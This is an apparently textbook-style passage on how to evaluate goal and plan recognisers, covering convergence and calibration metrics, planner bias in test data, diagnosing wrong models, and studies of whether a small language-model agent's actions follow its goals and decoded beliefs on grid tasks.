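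That average can favour the worse recogniser. Suppose two players take three actions each. Recogniser 1 is right about the first player from the first action but never right about the second. Recogniser 2 is right about the first player from the first action and about the second player from the second action. Recogniser 1 has a convergence point of 1/3 = 0.33, and recogniser 2 has (1/3 + 2/3)/2 = 0.5. Lower is better, so recogniser 1 looks faster, but only because the average leaves out the player it never recognised. Min and colleagues' *standardised convergence point* treats a failure as if the recogniser had converged one action after the end. The second player then counts as 4/3, and recogniser 1's score becomes (1/3 + 4/3)/2 = 0.83.

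The correction changed which recogniser scored best in a comparison on two educational games with 137 and 828 players. A recurrent neural network had the best accuracy, convergence rate and standardised convergence point, but not the best convergence point by the old definition. For long sequences, however, a penalty of one action is very small. Players of one game took about 86 actions per goal, so a recogniser that never finds the goal scores 87/86, or about 1.01, while one that finds it at the last action scores 1. A designer who thinks a late answer is much better than none needs a larger penalty.

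A recogniser can also be far too confident early on and still be right in the end. Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, describe a pedestrian partway through an intersection with four exits, whose path so far fits two of them. Suppose half of such pedestrians take each of those two exits. At this point, one recogniser gives a probability of 0.95 to one of them and another gives 0.5 to each, but both identify the right exit by the end. Their final accuracy is the same, but the first would badly mislead a waiting driver about half the time.

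### Whether probabilities match frequencies

A recogniser is *calibrated* if the things it gives a probability of 0.7 turn out to be true 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Suppose two forecasters predict whether each passing car will leave at the next exit, and both are right 60 per cent of the time. If one always gives its answer a probability of 0.9 and the other always gives 0.6, only the second is calibrated.

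The *log loss* of a forecast is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The two forecasters' average losses are

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.9 + 0.4 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.98 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4) \approx 0.67$$

A forecaster who knew nothing and always said 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69. The overconfident forecaster has a higher loss than this, even though their guesses are better than chance. Nearly all of it comes from the errors, since each error has a loss of 2.3 and each correct forecast has a loss of 0.1.

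The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false. It penalises extreme errors less than log loss, which is infinite if a recogniser gives zero probability to something that happens. The Brier score for a question with two possible answers can't exceed 1.

The *expected calibration error* measures calibration alone. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) defines it by sorting $N$ predictions into bins $B_m$ with similar confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

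$$ECE = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

The same three forecasters have these scores:

| Probability given to the favoured answer | Log loss | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Always 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.6 in every case has zero calibration error if the event happens 60% of the time, but these forecasts don't show in which cases the event is more likely. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), which tests whether AI agents know when a task is feasible, therefore also reports a ranking measure, the chance that a randomly chosen feasible task gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen infeasible one. A good ranking isn't enough either, because halving every probability in a set of calibrated forecasts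 would make them too low without changing the ranking.

Calibration errors in different contexts can also cancel. Suppose a recogniser gives a probability of 0.9 that each car will stay in its lane, and makes half its predictions in light traffic and half in heavy traffic. If it is right 98 per cent of the time in light traffic and 82 per cent in heavy traffic, its overall calibration error is zero, even though it is underconfident in light traffic and overconfident in heavy traffic.

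Trained classifiers are probably overconfident because they fit a limited set of examples too closely. Anschel and Keren instead blame training with log loss, which they say rewards putting all the probability on the goal the agent turned out to have. But over many cases, accurate probabilities get the best log loss, as the example of the two forecasters shows. Their method learns how people move towards a given exit, then applies Bayes' rule. On recorded pedestrians and vehicles, it still gave several exits a real chance in ambiguous cases where other recognisers settled on one too soon.

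### Testing on the next action

All of these measures can score predictions of the next action instead of the plan, which doesn't require knowing the agent's actual plan. In the three-node highway example, averaging over plans gave a probability of 0.28 that the car would return to the middle lane, and using only the most probable plan gave 0.02. If 28 per cent of such cars do return, the average log loss is 0.59 for the forecast that averages over plans and 1.11 for the one that uses only the most probable plan.

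A program can predict actions well and still be wrong about the agent's beliefs and desires, because different minds can produce the same behaviour. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) argue that without records of people's true mental states, nobody can tell whether a program has inferred a belief or only something correlated with it. They therefore simulate pedestrians with known preferences among 24 places and known false beliefs that some of those places are closed. Their program infers both the preferences and the false beliefs, and uses them to predict where a pedestrian is going.

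This design also lets the researchers change an inferred belief and check whether the prediction changes sensibly. When they marked a place as closed in a pedestrian's beliefs, the program gave that place a lower probability of being the destination, though the effect was not simple. The simulation is built on the same assumptions as the program about how beliefs and desires produce behaviour, so success in simulation is only a first step towards trusting the program with real pedestrians.

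### Learning from adventure-game players

Computer games record everything a player does, and researchers used them early to test recognisers on real people. In *Knowledge acquisition for goal prediction in a multi-user adventure game*, Albrecht, Nicholson and Zukerman (1998) learned the probability tables of dynamic Bayesian networks from players' logs. In this work and a companion paper of the same year, they predicted a player's next action, next location and current quest. They compared several networks with different dependencies between these variables, and reported high accuracy in predicting goals, even with sparse and noisy data. Having the program learn which actions were significant made the best networks faster without reducing their accuracy.

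Mott, Lee and Lester (2006), in *Probabilistic Goal Recognition in Interactive Narrative Environments*, adapted the approach to a medical mystery game with 20 goals, 300 possible actions and over 50 locations. They collected about 20,000 records from 40 players. In their network, the player's previous goal $g'$ and the state of the story $n$ influence the present goal $g$. The goal influences where the player goes, $l$, and the goal and location together influence what the player does, $a$. Leaving out factors that are the same for every goal, the posterior is

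$$P(g \mid \text{observations}) \propto P(g \mid g', n_t) \prod_{i=1}^{t} P(l_i \mid l_{i-1}, g)\,P(a_i \mid a_{i-1}, l_i, g)$$

They also tried a simpler model that treats the records as independent given the goal, which is a common source of overconfidence. Suppose a player stands in the laboratory for ten records, and being there favours one goal by 2 to 1. The simpler model multiplies the odds by 2 ten times, giving 1,024 to 1, although the last nine records add almost no evidence. The network largely avoids this error because it takes the player's previous location into account, and a player who was in the laboratory a moment ago will probably still be there whatever the goal.

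Mott and colleagues knew the players' true goals because they assigned them through on-screen messages. These labels are reliable, but they don't show how often players would choose each goal themselves. Min and colleagues used the goals that players went on to achieve as labels, and assumed that each sequence of actions served only one goal. This method can be used for free play, but it mislabels the actions of a player who was exploring or had first tried for something else. Synnaeve and Bessière (2011), in *A Bayesian Model for Plan Recognition in RTS Games Applied to StarCraft*, avoided hand-labelling by using replays of a strategy game to learn to predict what an opponent will build.

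Players also change as they learn. Gold (2010), in *Training Goal Recognition Online from Low-Level Inputs in an Action-Adventure Game*, tried to infer whether a player was exploring, fighting or returning to town. A model trained on newcomers' first attempts recognised their goals no better than one trained on the experimenter's play, but models trained on their later attempts did significantly better. Tests of a recogniser for regular users should therefore include later sessions, and tests of one for new users should include people who contributed no training data.

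### Test plans that come from one planner

Planning-based recognisers are seldom tested on real people. Generating the test behaviour with a similar planning program, which Abdelwahed and colleagues criticise, can favour recognisers that search in the same way. When several plans are equally good, a planner may choose between them arbitrarily, for example by the order in which the modeller listed the actions. Suppose a planner for the space station always shuts off experiment 1 before experiment 2. A recogniser that breaks ties in the same way would predict that order and do very well in the test, but real operators might use the other order half the time.

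Abdelwahed and colleagues published their remedy in February 2026. They took the five plans for each goal from a *top-k planner*, which returns the $k$ best plans instead of one, and removed some of the actions at random. A recogniser's *version coverage score* for a goal is the share of that goal's plans from which the recogniser infers the right goal. In one example with four possible towers of blocks and half the actions missing, a landmark-based recogniser inferred the right tower from one of the five plans, a score of 0.2.

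The table gives the percentage of the recogniser's selections that counted as correct, depending on how many of the five plans it had to get right. The last column is the average over all five requirements, from one plan to five:

| Actions seen | At least one plan | At least three plans | All five plans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57 | 31 | 13 | 34 |
| 30% | 78 | 61 | 35 | 59 |
| 50% | 90 | 80 | 54 | 76 |
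| 70% | 95 | 90 | 77 | 88 |
| 100% | 95 | 95 | 93 | 95 |

These figures show that the recogniser's success depends heavily on which plan it is given, but they are weaker evidence of planner bias, because a stricter requirement lowers the score whichever planner produced the plans. For example, a recogniser with an independent 50 per cent chance of getting each of five plans right would get at least one right 97 per cent of the time and all five right 3 per cent of the time.

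The average is closer to a success rate on single plans, so it is fairer to compare with older tests. On Gusmão and colleagues' standard problems, a landmark-based recogniser had a precision of 39 per cent with a tenth of the actions visible, 64 per cent with half and 89 per cent with all of them. By this rough comparison, the new plans aren't consistently harder. Abdelwahed and colleagues compare the old and new problems using a more lenient measure, which also gives credit for rejecting wrong goals. With a tenth of the actions visible, the recogniser scored 85 per cent on the old problems. On the new ones, it scored 76 per cent if it had to get all five plans right and 89 per cent if one was enough.

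The objection is still a good one, and the remedy takes little effort. But the study tested only one recogniser, and all five plans came from one planner, whose best plans may differ only in the order of a few steps. A more convincing test would compare several recognisers on plans from unrelated planners and from people, to see whether their ranking changes. The paper also suggests using more diverse planners as a next step.

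*Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) varies the agent's costs instead. Its simulated agents plan with a cost map that the observer can't see, so their routes may look wasteful. This tests how well a recogniser works when its model of the agent's preferences is wrong, which is probably more common outside the laboratory than an unfamiliar way of breaking ties.

### Signs of a wrong model

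Once a recogniser is in use, nobody may know the true plans, and the posteriors alone won't reveal a wrong model. Other signs are more useful:

| Sign | What it suggests | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Every candidate gives the observed actions a low probability | A plan is missing, or the model allows too little for error | Look at the most surprising actions and add plans that would explain them |
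| Confidence swings from one plan to another and back | The agent changes or mixes plans, or the recogniser counts the same evidence repeatedly | Allow changes of plan, and check whether observations depend on each other |
| Confident errors cluster in one context | The model lacks a cause that matters there, or is wrong about what the agent believes there | Score that context separately and add the missing variable |

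Any long sequence of actions has a low probability, even under the right model, so the first sign needs a standard of comparison. The model's own probabilities supply one, because they can be used to calculate its expected log loss. Suppose a recogniser gives each of 100 cars a probability of 0.28 of returning to the middle lane. If that probability is right and the cars behave independently, the average loss should be about 0.59 and will seldom differ from that by more than 0.1. If half the cars return, the loss will be about 0.80, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance. A loss far below 0.59 would also count against the model, because it would mean that fewer cars returned than predicted.

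There is also a limit on how often a recogniser's confidence should swing. If its model is right and the agent keeps to one plan, a plan given a probability of 0.95 is wrong in 5 per cent of cases. Let $f$ be the share of these cases in which the probability later falls to 0.05 or less. The plan is wrong in at least 95 per cent of those, so $0.95f$ can't exceed 0.05, and $f$ is at most about 5 per cent. By the same argument, the probability should fall this far and then return to 0.95 in fewer than three cases in a thousand. A recogniser whose confidence falls and recovers like this every few minutes has a wrong model. The remedy may be to let goals change, as in the version of Baker and colleagues' maze model that best matched people's judgements.

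Errors that cluster in one context are easier to interpret. For instance, if the recogniser's confident mistakes about lane changes mostly happen near a junction, drivers there may be responding to a sign that the model leaves out. But someone who tests 20 contexts at the usual 5 per cent level should expect about one to look bad by chance, so it is worth checking a suspicious context on new data before changing the model.

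### A hypothesis for unlisted plans

Lesh and Etzioni (1995) built a goal recogniser for Unix users, which repeatedly removes goals inconsistent with the user's actions. If such a program removed every goal, the modeller would know that its list of goals was incomplete. A Bayesian recogniser that allows for noise never rules out every goal, because each one keeps some probability. The modeller can instead add a hypothesis that the agent has a plan not on the list.

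The hypothesis that the agent has an unlisted plan needs a prior and a likelihood. In an invented example, its prior is 0.02 and it gives each of five possible actions a probability of 0.2. If a driver takes an action that has a probability of only 0.05 under the listed plans taken together, the odds of an unlisted plan rise by a factor of 0.2/0.05 = 4. After three such actions, the probability of an unlisted plan is 0.57, and after four it is 0.84.

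The listed plans keep 98 per cent of their prior, so the recogniser's total log loss over an episode can rise only slightly, by at most $-\ln 0.98$, or about 0.02. In return, the recogniser stops making confident forecasts from plans that don't fit.

The larger problem is that when the hypothesis is the most probable, it predicts the next action no better than chance, so a program that relies on it can only ask, wait or call for help. Its likelihood is also rather arbitrary, because it depends on how finely the modeller divides up the actions. If that likelihood is too high, the recogniser will treat ordinary mistakes as signs of an unknown plan. And the hypothesis does little to reveal a missing plan that resembles a listed one, just as Jack delivering a bag at the airport looks like Jack taking a trip.

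False alarms are a particular problem in security. A system like that of Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka flags harmless behaviour that nobody thought to list as normal, whereas a program that looks only for behaviour known to be suspicious, such as leaving a suitcase in a crowded area, does not. Suppose one passenger in 10,000 is hostile, and the alarm goes off for 90 per cent of hostile passengers and 1 per cent of the others. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be for a hostile passenger. The alarm may still be worth having if the check that follows is quick and polite.

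### Language models as the observed agents

Two studies from 2026 examine whether goals and beliefs predict the actions of a language-model agent. In both, the agent is GPT-OSS-20B, the small model that did comparatively well as a goal recogniser. It has to reach a goal square on a grid drawn in text, one step at a time.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model agent's actions on grids with optimal ones. The agent did worse on larger and more crowded grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When the agent needed a key to open a door on the way, it always reached the goal, and 98.7 per cent of its actions were optimal. An observer who knew the goal and assumed good planning would have predicted these actions very well.

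The researchers then removed the door, so the key was useless. The agent still made the best move 97.2 per cent of the time, but three quarters of its other moves took it towards the key. Some of these may be coincidence, since a random wrong move will often go that way. In another test, two routes were equally short, and the agent picked up a useless key on one of them 67 per cent of the time. Errors clustered like this suggest that the model of the agent is missing something, here an attraction to keys that doesn't serve the goal.

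In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the Boltzmann rule to infer what the agent valued from 3,194 of its decisions on a grid with a key and a door. The inferred values predicted 45.2 per cent of actions in a held-out test, compared with 25 per cent for a random guess among the four directions. When the researchers made the agent act without reasoning first, prediction accuracy was only 29.2 per cent.

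They also estimated the agent's beliefs about its position, the key and the door by training classifiers on the model's internal activity. The *belief-action gap* is the difference in expected value, under these beliefs, between the best action and the one the agent takes. Suppose the agent believes there is an 80 per cent chance that it is in square A and a 20 per cent chance that it is in B. Going up is worth 1 in A and 0 in B, while going right is worth 0 in A and 0.5 in B. Going up has an expected value of 0.8 and going right has 0.1, so going right leaves a gap of 0.7. The average gap fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 after it.

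These results could mean that the agent has a goal and a rough map, and that reasoning brings its actions into line with them. Arghal and colleagues found its actions broadly consistent with the beliefs they decoded, and the smaller gap after reasoning also supports this interpretation. The results could also mean that the agent often has the relevant information but doesn't act on it. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues describe, the model's output correctly described a wall blocking its way, but the model then walked into it.

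The smaller gap is weaker evidence for the first reading than it looks, because the decoded beliefs became vaguer after reasoning. They gave the exact position correctly 13 per cent of the time, down from 35 per cent. Vaguer beliefs tend to bring the expected values of different actions closer together, which can shrink the gap even if the agent chooses no better. The 45 per cent figure isn't decisive evidence for the second reading, because it comes from a simple model of value that looks only one step ahead, and because the agent's choices were partly random. But the same method recovered much more when the researchers trained it on a planner's optimal actions, so the method alone probably doesn't explain the shortfall.

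On balance, the goal the researchers assigned seems to predict this agent's actions better than the values they inferred from its behaviour do. The comparison is rough, because the grids differed and several moves can be optimal at once. It also covers only one small model on simple grids, and stronger models may act on their beliefs more consistently.

An observer with access to the model can predict its next move more directly. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the agent's reasoning at many points and made it choose a direction. In half of the decisions, its preferred move stopped changing by 49 per cent of the way through the reasoning, usually long before the text announced a choice. An observer can use this method to predict the move without modelling what the agent believes or wants, but it doesn't help them predict what the agent would do on a new grid.
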